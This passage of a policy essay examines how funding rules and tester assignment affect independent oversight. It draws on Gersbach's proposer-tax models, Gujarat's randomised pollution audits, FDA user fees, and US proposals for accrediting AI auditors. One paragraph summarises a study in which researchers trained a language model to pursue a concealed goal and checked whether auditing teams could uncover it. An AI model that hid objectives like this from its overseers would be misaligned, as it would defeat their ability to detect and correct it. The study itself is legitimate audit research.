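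If the project is worth £3 to each winner, however, she does propose it, and it passes. Each winner comes out 50p ahead, the 40 per cent whose votes she bought break even, and the other half of the country loses £2.50 each. The average loss is £1.20 per head. That is worse than the 95p the country could have lost on the same project with no rules, because exempting people from a tax wastes less than collecting it and handing it back. (Without rules the loss could also be much larger, since a proposer who pays no tax has no reason to avoid pointless subsidies.)

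A project with so few winners must be worth at least £12.50 to each of them for its benefits to cover even the basic £1.25 tax. Equal taxes stop projects worth less than £2.50 to each winner but let through all the wasteful ones worth more than that.

*Tax Rules* proves that equal taxes protect citizens against "lobby projects", which it defines narrowly as projects with few winners, each of whom gains less than each loser loses when everyone pays an equal share of the cost. In the example, each loser would lose £1.25, so a project counts only if it is worth less than £2.50 to each winner. The proof covers every lobby project whose winners make up less than λ/(2(1 + λ)) of the population, which is a tenth in the example. The more wasteful taxes are, the wider the protection, because buying votes costs the proposer more.

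Gersbach and colleagues also consider a rule that everyone must receive the same subsidy, with no rule on taxes. The proposer then exempts herself from tax and proposes the largest subsidy allowed, which everyone else also receives. If the maximum is £5, the government collects £6.25 per head to hand £5 back. The equal-subsidy rule is never better than having no rules at all.

If taxes and subsidies must both be equal, nobody can buy votes. A project passes only if the people who gain from it can outvote everyone else, so both of the bad projects above fail, but so do some good ones. Suppose a project again costs £1.25 per head and is worth £5 each to 40 per cent of citizens, or £2 per head overall. The other 60 per cent vote it down. If only taxes had to be equal, the proposer would have had to compensate just a tenth of the citizens, and the project would have passed with a tax of £1.43.

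| Rules | A tenth gain £2 each | A tenth gain £3 each | Four tenths gain £5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes, loses at least £1.05 | Passes, loses at least 95p | Passes, gains at most 75p |
| Equal taxes | No project | Passes, loses £1.20 | Passes, gains 71p |
| Equal subsidies (maximum £5) | Passes, loses £2.30 | Passes, loses £2.20 | Passes, loses 50p |
| Both equal | Fails | Fails | Fails |

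Gains and losses in the table are averages per head. Requiring only equal subsidies is a mistake, but the best of the other three options depends on which projects people are likely to propose. Gersbach and colleagues work this out for local projects such as hospitals and bridges, which benefit a minority and leave everyone else unaffected. Suppose a tenth of citizens gain £3 each from such a project, and its cost per head is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. Requiring only equal taxes is better when that maximum is below 40p. Above that, it is better to require equal subsidies as well, even though this prevents the few good projects along with the many bad ones.

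### Why a proposer might improve her own project

Equal taxes also give the proposer a reason to improve her project. With no rules, she pays no tax and always gets her way, so she has no reason to make the project cheaper or more useful to others. Under equal taxes she pays *V\**, so anything that lowers it saves her money.

For example, the winner who gains £3 pays £2.50 in tax. She could cut the project's cost from £1 to 80p, make the project worth 50p to each loser, or redesign it so that a fifth of citizens win instead of a tenth. Any one of these would reduce her tax to £2. If both taxes and subsidies must be equal, she still benefits from finding more winners when that gives her a majority, and from cutting costs when she already has one, but never from making the project better for the losers.

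This result is attractive for research funding because a proposer usually knows better than anyone how to make a programme cheaper or broader. If Northgate had needed votes from other research groups, it might have opened its call to those that work with conversational traps.

But an improved project can still be bad for the country. Suppose each winner gains £2.20, so nobody proposes the project at a tax of £2.50. If the proposer finds a way to build it for 80p per head, the tax falls to £2 and the project passes. The country then loses 98p per head on a project that nobody would have proposed without the improvement.

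Gersbach, Hahn and Imhof (2013) changed the emphasis in the journal version. They dropped improvement from the abstract and added an axiomatic characterisation of the strictest regime, a list of properties that only this regime satisfies. They still write in the abstract that tax rules "may" stop inefficient projects that benefit a small minority. "May" is the right word because many such projects get past the threshold.

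### What happens when the proposer is an AI developer?

The argument below extends Gersbach and colleagues' model to a developer that proposes a safety programme. Their work doesn't discuss AI, and the winners in their model are citizens, not companies. The extension is an inference from their formula, and nobody has observed such a rule at work in AI safety.

General taxation, which pays for most public safety research, would hardly restrain a developer. Suppose 30 million taxpayers, including the developer, split the cost of a £10 million programme equally, at 33p each. With the same waste and the same majority as before, the threshold is about £1.11, so the tax would deter only a developer that expected to gain less than that. Real companies pay more tax than a typical citizen, but a company that pays £1 in every £100,000 of a country's taxes would still contribute only £100 to the programme.

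So a funding rule for AI safety has to make the developer pay a real share of the cost. The closest match to the model would be a fund in which, say, ten developers pay equal levies and vote on projects. A £10 million programme costs each of them £1 million, or £1.25 million with waste. If five of the ten must agree and only the proposer benefits, the figures match the worked example, in millions. A company that would gain £2 million makes no proposal, while one that would gain £3 million buys four votes with side payments, perhaps as research contracts.

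The rule would be easy to weaken. If developers could pay in model credits, a company might contribute credits with a list price of £1 million that cost it £300,000 to provide. Exemptions would do more damage. *Tax Rules* concludes in its section on robustness that the proposer must pay like everyone else, because an exempt proposer has less reason to keep wasteful taxes down. Voluntary contributions, like OpenAI's to the Alignment Project, don't restrain proposals in this way either, because a company can decide to give after it has seen what the money will buy.

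Equal levies would also be unfair to small companies. Gersbach and colleagues expect similar results from progressive taxes when incomes differ, which suggests basing the levy on revenue. But a start-up that pays 1 per cent of the fund would lose little from a wasteful proposal, so a large developer could ask a friendly start-up to submit one on its behalf.

The model also assumes that the proposer's own subsidy is too small to matter. In a country of millions, giving one citizen £5 adds almost nothing to anybody's tax, so under equal taxes alone the proposer always takes the largest subsidy she can get and the results stay the same. Gersbach and colleagues say this holds for any large number of voters, but it doesn't hold for ten companies. Suppose the company that gains £2 million from the programme adds a contract for itself that brings £1 million of pure profit. Every company's levy rises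 to £2.75 million, which includes the extra money for the four companies whose votes the proposer needs. The proposer gets £3 million and pays £2.75 million, so it goes ahead with a programme that the levy would otherwise have stopped.

Some companies stand to gain too much for any levy to deter them. If a £10 million programme would make one company's testing method the normal choice for every regulator, the programme might be worth £50 million to that company, which would willingly pay the whole cost. Judging by Anthropic's campaign donations, a levy of a few million would not deter a large developer that cared about the outcome. If the company did pay for everything, taxpayers would lose no money, and the harm would come from regulators using a worse test.

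The ten companies' votes also leave out the public. A programme might be worth £2 million to its proposer and £12 million to people who use AI models, which together is more than the £12.5 million it costs. The proposer still wouldn't suggest it, because the levy would cost it £2.5 million. Six companies that all wanted lenient tests could also outvote the other four and fund a programme to develop them, paying £1.25 million each without having to compensate anyone. Equal payments only restrain a minority that wants to spend other people's money.

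In practice, an official or a panel usually decides, and neither pays the levy. The proposer has no votes to buy, so it pays only its own share of the cost. In the ten-company fund that share is £1.25 million, half the earlier threshold. To restore the £2.5 million threshold, the rule would have to charge the proposer 20 per cent of the cost instead of 10. A competent official might reject the bad proposals that the lower threshold lets through, but ministries consider funding rules partly because their officials find it hard to judge such proposals.

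Developers might be as self-serving in arguing over the funding rule as in the proposals the rule is meant to prevent. In *Tax Rules*, citizens choose the rule before they know who will win or lose from future projects, so they all want the one that is best on average. But AI developers already know a good deal about their own position. A large developer would probably lobby for equal payments that its smaller rivals could barely afford, and a small one for payments based on revenue.

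### Standards need no budget

A technical standard costs the government almost nothing, so in the model it is a project with *k* = 0. It burdens the people who have to comply with it, or harms others if it is weak, which makes *Vl* negative. *Tax Rules* discusses a similar case, economic reforms such as opening a market to competition.

A funding rule can still affect such a reform if the proposer must buy votes with public money. Suppose a tenth of citizens win and the reform costs each loser £1, with the other figures as before. The proposer must then compensate 40 per cent of citizens, and equal taxes stop her unless she gains at least £1. But a standards committee has no public money to hand out. A company that needs votes there can offer to support another company's clause, and a rule on who pays taxes doesn't affect that exchange.

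A committee without subsidies works like the strictest regime in the model, in which a proposal passes if enough members gain from it. Gersbach and colleagues show that this regime gives the best possible outcome for economic reforms if good reforms benefit a large majority and bad ones benefit only a small group. It also prevents a reform from passing one year and being reversed the next, because too few people would gain from reversing it. Under the other three regimes, proposers could keep overturning each other's reforms.

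Standards committees are a poor fit for the model's assumption that everyone affected has a vote or a representative who votes as they would. A majority of JTC 21's members might gain from a weak standard for recruitment software while the losses fell on job applicants, who aren't on the committee. Public money could help by paying for more consumer and worker representatives, as the EU already does on a small scale. Changing who votes probably matters more for a standard than changing what the proposer pays.

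### Splitting the power over money

A government could also divide the decision between two bodies, so that neither controls both how much is spent and what it is spent on. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) analyse this arrangement for an executive and a legislature in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*. They argue that elections alone do not stop officials from abusing their power, and that separate bodies help only if their interests conflict and neither can act without the other's agreement. Each body then has a reason to stop the other from wasting money. The conflict can also reveal information that officials would otherwise keep from voters.

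Dividing power over spending can make matters worse if those who share it don't need each other's agreement. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) warn of this "common pool" problem in a companion paper. If five departments can each add an AI testing programme to the same national budget without asking the others, each gets all the credit for its own programme, while taxpayers see only one combined bill. As a result, all five spend too much.

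CAISI's funding depends on two House committees, so it meets the condition about agreement, and it has stayed flat. *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (1997), a third paper by the same economists, suggests a possible reason. It compares a presidential system like the American one with a parliamentary system, where power is less divided, and finds that the parliamentary system wastes more but leaves things that benefit everyone less underfunded. UK AISI's growing budget fits this finding, though two countries are weak evidence.

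Splitting the budget restrains officials more than it restrains companies. A developer with friends in both bodies can get the same proposal through both. The split helps against lobbying only if one body has a reason to resist the company, for example because it is accountable for total spending and gets no credit for the programme.

*New Forms of Democracy* (Gersbach, 2022) describes a version closer to a funding rule, in which a parliament would vote first on the year's maximum deficit and later on a budget that stays within it. Gersbach thinks this might reduce wasteful local projects if different people made the two proposals. Nobody has yet modelled the idea formally. The House ceiling on CAISSI's funding already works in a similar way. A ceiling limits how much a proposer can spend, but it doesn't make her pay any of the cost, so she has as much reason as before to steer the money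 towards herself.

### Letting the losers answer

A proposer has less power if someone else can reply with a better proposal. In *Channeling the final say in politics*, Gersbach, Imhof and Tejada (2019) designed a procedure in which a member of the minority makes a proposal, a member of the majority makes a counterproposal, and everyone votes between the two. Neither proposer may receive more money than anyone else. An earlier version, *Channeling the Say in Political Decision Bodies*, states this condition as a ban on subsidies for proposers.

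Suppose seven legislators are considering a project that costs nothing to carry out. Three would gain £3 each and four would lose £1 each, so it is worth £5 in total, but a simple majority would reject it. One of the three winners proposes the project together with a set of payments. She and the second proposer, one of the losers, must each pay £6, and the other three losers receive £4 each. Everyone except the two proposers would end up with £3.

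The second proposer would be £7 worse off, so she needs a counterproposal that can win four votes. She could propose dropping the project, but winning enough votes would require paying two colleagues £3 each, and her share of those payments would be £1.20. She loses only £1 if she proposes the same project with no payments, and the three winners vote with her because ties go to the second proposal. The legislature therefore adopts a worthwhile project without paying any of its members.

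The first proposal works as a threat because it replaces the status quo as the reversion point, the outcome if the second proposal fails. If the project were worth only £1 to each winner, it would do more harm than good, and the second proposer could block it for 40p. The first proposer would foresee this and leave things as they are.

With seven members, the procedure still leads to some mistakes. If each winner gains £2, the project is worth having, but it fails because blocking it costs the second proposer only 80p. With 101 members, the mistakes nearly disappear, and happen only if each winner gains between about £1.02 and £1.06 for every £1 that each loser loses.

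People who use the procedure have to know who wins, who loses and whether the project is worthwhile. When some people gain or lose much more than others, it also matters which loser gets to respond. *Channeling the final say in politics* therefore adds an earlier stage in which legislators bid to make the first proposal and elect the person who makes the second. A ministry is unlikely to run such an auction before issuing a call for research proposals.

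A ministry could still use the two main ideas. When a developer suggests a programme, the ministry could invite a reply from somebody who would bear the cost or lose the opportunity, such as researchers who use a different method. It could also bar anyone who helped write a call from receiving money under it, which would stop the company in the ten-member fund from adding a profitable contract for itself.

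The bar would do less to deter self-serving proposals from Northgate, which would benefit from research on its product even if another organisation received all the money. A strict bar might also lead the best-qualified scientists to withhold their advice so that they could apply for funding later.

Gersbach (2022) describes several other rules for proposers. In one, a proposer pays a fee if the proposal wins too few votes. This would discourage frivolous proposals, but a £100,000 fee that a large developer would barely notice could deter a university group from proposing anything.

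Another rule requires two majorities, one among the people who would pay for a project and one among those who wouldn't. It works well on the three projects in the table above. Suppose everyone who is taxed pays the same amount. In the project where winners gain £3 each, they won't accept a tax above £3. They must also make up at least half of those who pay, so at most a fifth of citizens can be taxed. That raises at most 60p per citizen, less than the £1.25 needed, so the project fails. The project worth £2 to each winner raises even less and also fails. The good project, from which 40 per cent of citizens gain £5 each, passes if the winners alone pay £3.13 each, because nobody else has a reason to object.

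For AI safety, such a rule might require separate approval from the developers who pay a levy and from representatives of the public. Six developers who wanted lenient tests would then need the public's consent to get them. The rule would still let some wasteful projects through. In the example with few winners, a project worth £6.25 to each winner could pass, although its benefits would cover only half its cost.

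These rules can't simply be combined. *Tax Rules* requires the proposer to pay tax, but in *Democratic Provision of Divisible Public Goods* (2010) Gersbach gets the best possible outcome from a set of rules that exempts the proposer. That set also bans all subsidies and requires more than a simple majority, which presumably serves the same purpose as taxing the proposer in the other model. A government that adopted the exemption without the ban would let the proposer pay no tax and still hand out money. Gersbach warns that only further research can show whether the procedures he surveys would work in practice.

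## What happens when the tested company neither pays nor picks the tester?

Under the funding rules that Gersbach and colleagues studied, anyone can still make a proposal but has to pay part of the cost. Regulators in other fields have tried the simpler approach of stopping companies from hiring their own inspectors. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed how factories got their auditors.

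### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the more polluting factories in Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures a set list of air and water pollutants and fills in a standard report. Before the experiment, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, even though the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off an auditor for a false report, and didn't let a factory keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row.

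The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of the results. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose figures best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

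The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges repeated some readings there too, without warning the auditors that they might. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these factories as within the legal limit, most of them only just. The colleges found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 per cent.

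Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at factories assigned to them by lottery than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

The factories also became cleaner. A survey about six months after the last audits found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports this as a 28 per cent reduction in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Those factories probably improved most because the regulator was much more likely to punish large breaches.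 It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a factory was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where a factory exceeded it tenfold.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much the lottery achieved without the rest. They doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If a central fund paid auditors but factories still chose them, an auditor would have a reason to be known as lenient. If a lottery chose auditors but nobody checked their figures, a factory could offer its auditor a bribe. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but it is a comparison over time and not a randomised test.

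The trial also didn't test whether factories would accept a levy, because research funders paid for the audits. Between 26 and 36 per cent of factories in each group filed no audit in a given year, although the law let the regulator close them for it. Some had shut down or said the rules didn't apply to them, but there were signs that, under the old system, especially dirty factories were among those that didn't file. The trial lasted only two years, and the people repeating the readings might have started to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

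Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to factories, with no say from auditors or officials, and factories pay a fixed price. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that also require random assignment but leave the size of the fee, and how auditors receive it, to later guidelines.

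### Bond ratings and company accounts

Rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, used to charge investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds around 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. An issuer that pays can also switch agencies, so the study measures the combined effect of paying the agency and choosing it.

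American auditing gives some evidence on the effect of inspecting testers without changing who picks and pays them. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect audit firms and financed it largely with a compulsory fee on listed companies. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Some foreign governments wouldn't let the board inspect local auditors, which allowed Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) to compare auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Inspection therefore seems to help even when the client chooses and pays the auditor, though the countries that refused access may have differed in other ways.

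Laws that assign the tester have been harder to pass. In May 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to rate complex new securities. The final law replaced this with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

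### When the payers also negotiate the terms

American drug companies can't choose who reviews their products, but they pay much of the cost. The reviewers are public employees at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company generally pays the FDA a fee, now more than $4 million, with each application for a new drug, whether or not the agency approves it. Industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating medicines for people.

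The law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with industry over how fast it will review drugs and what the fees will pay for, then sends Congress a package. It must also consult patient and consumer groups and publish minutes of its talks with industry. If Congress doesn't renew the law, the agency loses the fees and would have to lay off reviewers. Because failing to renew would be so damaging, whoever writes the package has a great deal of power, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, and the companies that pay the fees help write it. In 2022 Congress passed the renewal on the last day before the old law expired. The current law runs until September 2027.

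Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that the FDA's median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that the FDA withdrew a slightly larger share of drugs for safety reasons after the fees began than before, though the size of the difference depended on the years compared.

The deadlines are more worrying than the money. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had about five and a half times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 28 times, and FDA staff disputed the data. But deadlines could plausibly have this effect, because a reviewer who is still unsure about a drug in the last week has to decide anyway.

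People also die when new drugs are delayed. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to new drugs under the fee system saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000 years at most. On those figures, the fees benefited patients as well as companies.

Industry's influence over scope is clearest in the restrictions on how the FDA could spend the fees. For the first ten years, the agency could use them to review new drugs, which companies wanted done quickly, but not to monitor for harm after a drug went on sale. Congress relaxed the restriction in 2002 and again in 2007. AI developers might similarly agree to pay for quick tests before a release but not for investigating what their models do afterwards.

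### A rival proposer in Swiss towns

In many Swiss municipalities, the local government proposes spending and an independent finance commission, elected by citizens, reviews it. Some commissions can only check the accounts after the money is spent. Others examine the budget and individual projects before citizens vote on them, publicly criticise them and can suggest cheaper versions. If the council proposes a sports hall for 9 million francs, the commission might tell the town meeting that a plainer one would cost 6 million, and citizens can vote for that instead. The commission won't run the sports hall, so it has little to gain from making it bigger.

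In *Auditors and Fiscal Policy* (2010), Mark Schelker and Reiner Eichenberger compared Swiss cantons that give local commissions this wider role with cantons that don't. Taxes and public spending were significantly lower where commissions could judge plans in advance. This is much weaker evidence than Gujarat's lottery, because Switzerland has only 26 cantons and thrifty voters may want both lower spending and stronger commissions. Lower spending also isn't always better, so a commission that examined AI testing budgets might be most useful if it could also say that a programme was too small or tested the wrong thing.

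### What reformers propose for AI

California's two AI auditor bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law in September 2026, but neither requires developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

The proposal closest to Gujarat's system comes from Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee auditing firms and assign them to audits. Developers could choose whether to take part, but those that did would not pick their auditors. They would pay fees to support the auditors, including new firms. The scope of an audit would depend heavily on whoever wrote the clearinghouse's benchmarks.

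The draft Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's broad bill of June 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit models, and frontier developers would have to use one. Developers could apparently choose any licensed auditor and, according to Transformer, would not have to follow its recommendations.

In July the same two legislators introduced the more detailed FRONTIER Act. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes how it would work. Large developers would publish a plan for controlling catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to retain a licensed organisation to judge whether the plan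 was good enough. The Commerce Department would issue the licences, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether there were enough assessors and whether they were independent.

The developer writes the plan, so it drafts much of what the auditor will examine. An assessor who can call the plan inadequate is a much stronger check on that than an auditor who can only confirm that the company followed it. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, would rather have the government review the most advanced models itself.

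| Scheme | Who pays | Who picks the tester | Who accredits testers | What the company can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat since 2015 | Factories, at a fixed price | Software, at random | The state regulator | Nothing, in law |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | To take part |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | CAISI | The auditor's recommendations |
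| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | The developer | The developer | The Commerce Department | A particular assessor |

Other proposals concentrate on what auditors can see and what they look for. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, and more than 30 other researchers published a framework that ranks audits on four levels. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the lowest level roughly matches today's limited outside testing, while the highest would be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries. Auditors at the highest level would check a company continuously and assume it might be trying to deceive them. A higher level gives auditors more information, but doesn't by itself stop a company from choosing a friendly auditor. Brundage's institute takes donations from employees of AI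 companies and from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance firm that might gain from more audits.

Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that audits would achieve little without institutions to support them. They proposed a national system for reporting harm from AI, and a separate board to accredit auditors and help them get access. The reporting system would do the most to take the choice of subject away from the company, because it would direct auditors to problems the developer had not selected. But it can't reveal dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone, which tests before release are meant to find.

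Developers could also pay into a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests having an independent nonprofit run the fund and set minimum standards for assessors, partly because competitors that pool money might otherwise break antitrust law. The proposed fund is modeled on the AI Safety Fund, which supports research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up that fund and at first had an outside institute manage it, but has since taken over the management itself, which shows that such a separation can lapse.

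A compulsory levy would be harder to escape. If Congress charged every developer in the FRONTIER Act's top class 0.1 per cent of its revenue, each would pay at least $5 million a year, and two of these payments together would match CAISSI's whole appropriation. A fairly small levy could be enough, because it would only need to stop an auditor's income from depending on the client's goodwill. Unlike the funding rules in *Tax Rules*, it would not need to discourage anyone from making proposals.

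### Would an opt-in fee reach the right companies?

Suppose that joining the clearinghouse costs a developer $5 million a year in fees and staff time. A developer with good safeguards joins because it expects a favourable report to bring in $8 million of extra business, while one with poor safeguards stays out because it expects an unfavourable report to cost it $20 million. The clearinghouse then audits only the developer that needs it less. This worry seems realistic, since many factories in Gujarat failed to file reports even when the law required it.

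Supporters of voluntary schemes reply that membership can be made valuable. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, lists market advantage, insurance and protection from lawsuits as possible rewards in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. Brundage expects business customers and insurers to start demanding audits whether or not governments do.

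Large enough rewards would work, but they could also protect a company that fails its audit. In the example, legal protection worth $30 million would persuade the developer with poor safeguards to join, and people harmed by its model would then find it harder to sue. To prevent this, the protection would have to depend on passing, but then the developer would have no reason to join until it had improved. Pressure from insurers is more promising because an insurer loses money if it relies on a lenient auditor. But an insurer cares about the claims it might have to pay, and those may not include a catastrophe too large for any policy to cover.

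An opt-in fee also gives the payers influence over the clearinghouse. If six developers each paid $5 million and one threatened to leave, the clearinghouse might quietly drop a test that the company disliked rather than risk losing a sixth of its income. The drug industry got faster reviews by negotiating over its fees, even though it had no legal right to stop paying them between renewals. An industry that could leave at any time would presumably bargain even harder. A compulsory levy with the rate written into law would remove most of that leverage.

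### Can a lottery work with so few testers?

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. AI developers rely on "a handful of small third-party groups" (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026), including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

A lottery can still help when few organisations are able to do the testing. Suppose four can test a frontier model and one of them is lenient. A developer that chooses its own tester can hire the lenient one every year, but a lottery would assign it that tester only about one year in four. The harder problem is that all four may want other work from the same few developers. A rule excluding anyone who had recently worked for the developer might leave only one eligible organisation, so the choice would no longer be random.

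Changing testers often is also wasteful if each one needs months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits. A three-year assignment would give a tester time to learn. Banning the tester from other contracts with that company during the assignment and for a while afterwards would protect the tester's independence, but few testers could afford to accept the ban unless the assignment paid well.

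Proponents expect the shortage to ease because steady fees would attract new auditing firms to the clearinghouse. Fathom likewise envisions a competitive market of licensed verifiers in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, and argues that competition would improve their tests.

The Gujarat audits are a reason for caution about that last claim. Auditors there also competed for customers, and they ended up selling audits for less than the required measurements cost. Competition improves testing if the customer wants accurate results, or if someone will notice inaccurate ones.

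### Checking the testers

The repeat readings in Gujarat worked because two honest people measuring the same chimney should get nearly the same figure. Testers of AI models can't yet expect that kind of agreement. Suppose one tester gets a model to complete 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and a second, with better tools and more attempts, gets it to complete 22. The first may have been lenient, unskilled or short of time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, on how hard it is to be sure that results mean much outside the test setting.

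A regulator could make results easier to compare by specifying the tools and the number of attempts. That would help catch a dishonest tester, but a developer that knew the procedure could prepare its model for the test, and a tester with a better idea could not use it.

Another method is to plant a flaw and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the goal, and the one that could only exchange messages with the model did not. An assigning body could occasionally send testers such a model and pay them more for finding the flaw, much as Gujarat's regulator could pay more for accurate readings. The body would know the right answer, though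 a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

The experiment also shows why assigning a tester isn't enough if the tester lacks access. Gujarat's auditors needed to collect water from a pipe, while an AI auditor may need some of a company's most valuable secrets. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to using outside assessors. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will probably tell an auditor less.

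Reformers have partial answers. Tech Policy Press's plan would accept only assessors with strong internal security. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that Europe's Code of Practice already expects developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access for testing. Government employees could do the tests that need the most secret information, while private firms review companies' procedures.

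A tester could buy access to models already on sale as an ordinary customer. The US road safety agency buys many of its crash-test cars from dealers, so that manufacturers can't supply specially prepared ones. An AI evaluator could similarly open an account without telling the developer. It would need legal protection from the developer's terms of use, and it couldn't test models that the company uses only internally.

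### Who controls the body that assigns the tests?

A government body that assigns testers could serve the companies, or the president, instead of the public. The Trump administration has already removed one director of CAISI and stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the centre would decide which auditors got a licence. An administration that disliked a strict auditor could refuse to renew its licence without dictating its findings.

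Garcia and Siegel Singh know about this danger. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and they propose that accredited private auditors do the testing under a clearinghouse created by Congress. This would put some distance between the president and the test results, but it would not protect the clearinghouse if the president could dismiss the people who ran it.

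Assigning auditors by lottery protects against favoritism better than a promise of neutrality does. If the clearinghouse published the list of eligible auditors and the method of the draw, anyone could check that it had assigned them fairly. But outsiders would still need to monitor the list, particularly while it was short, because removing an auditor changes the odds. If the clearinghouse removed the strictest of four auditors, the chance of drawing the most lenient would rise from a quarter to a third, even if the draw itself were fair. Rules could require the clearinghouse to give public reasons for removing an auditor and allow the auditor to appeal to a court.

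Broadband Breakfast quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The evidence from Gujarat supports her. Factories there cleaned up where an honest report could lead the regulator to cut off their power, but hardly changed where it would lead only to a letter. Under the draft Great American AI Act, a developer could release a model without acting on an honest report from its auditor.
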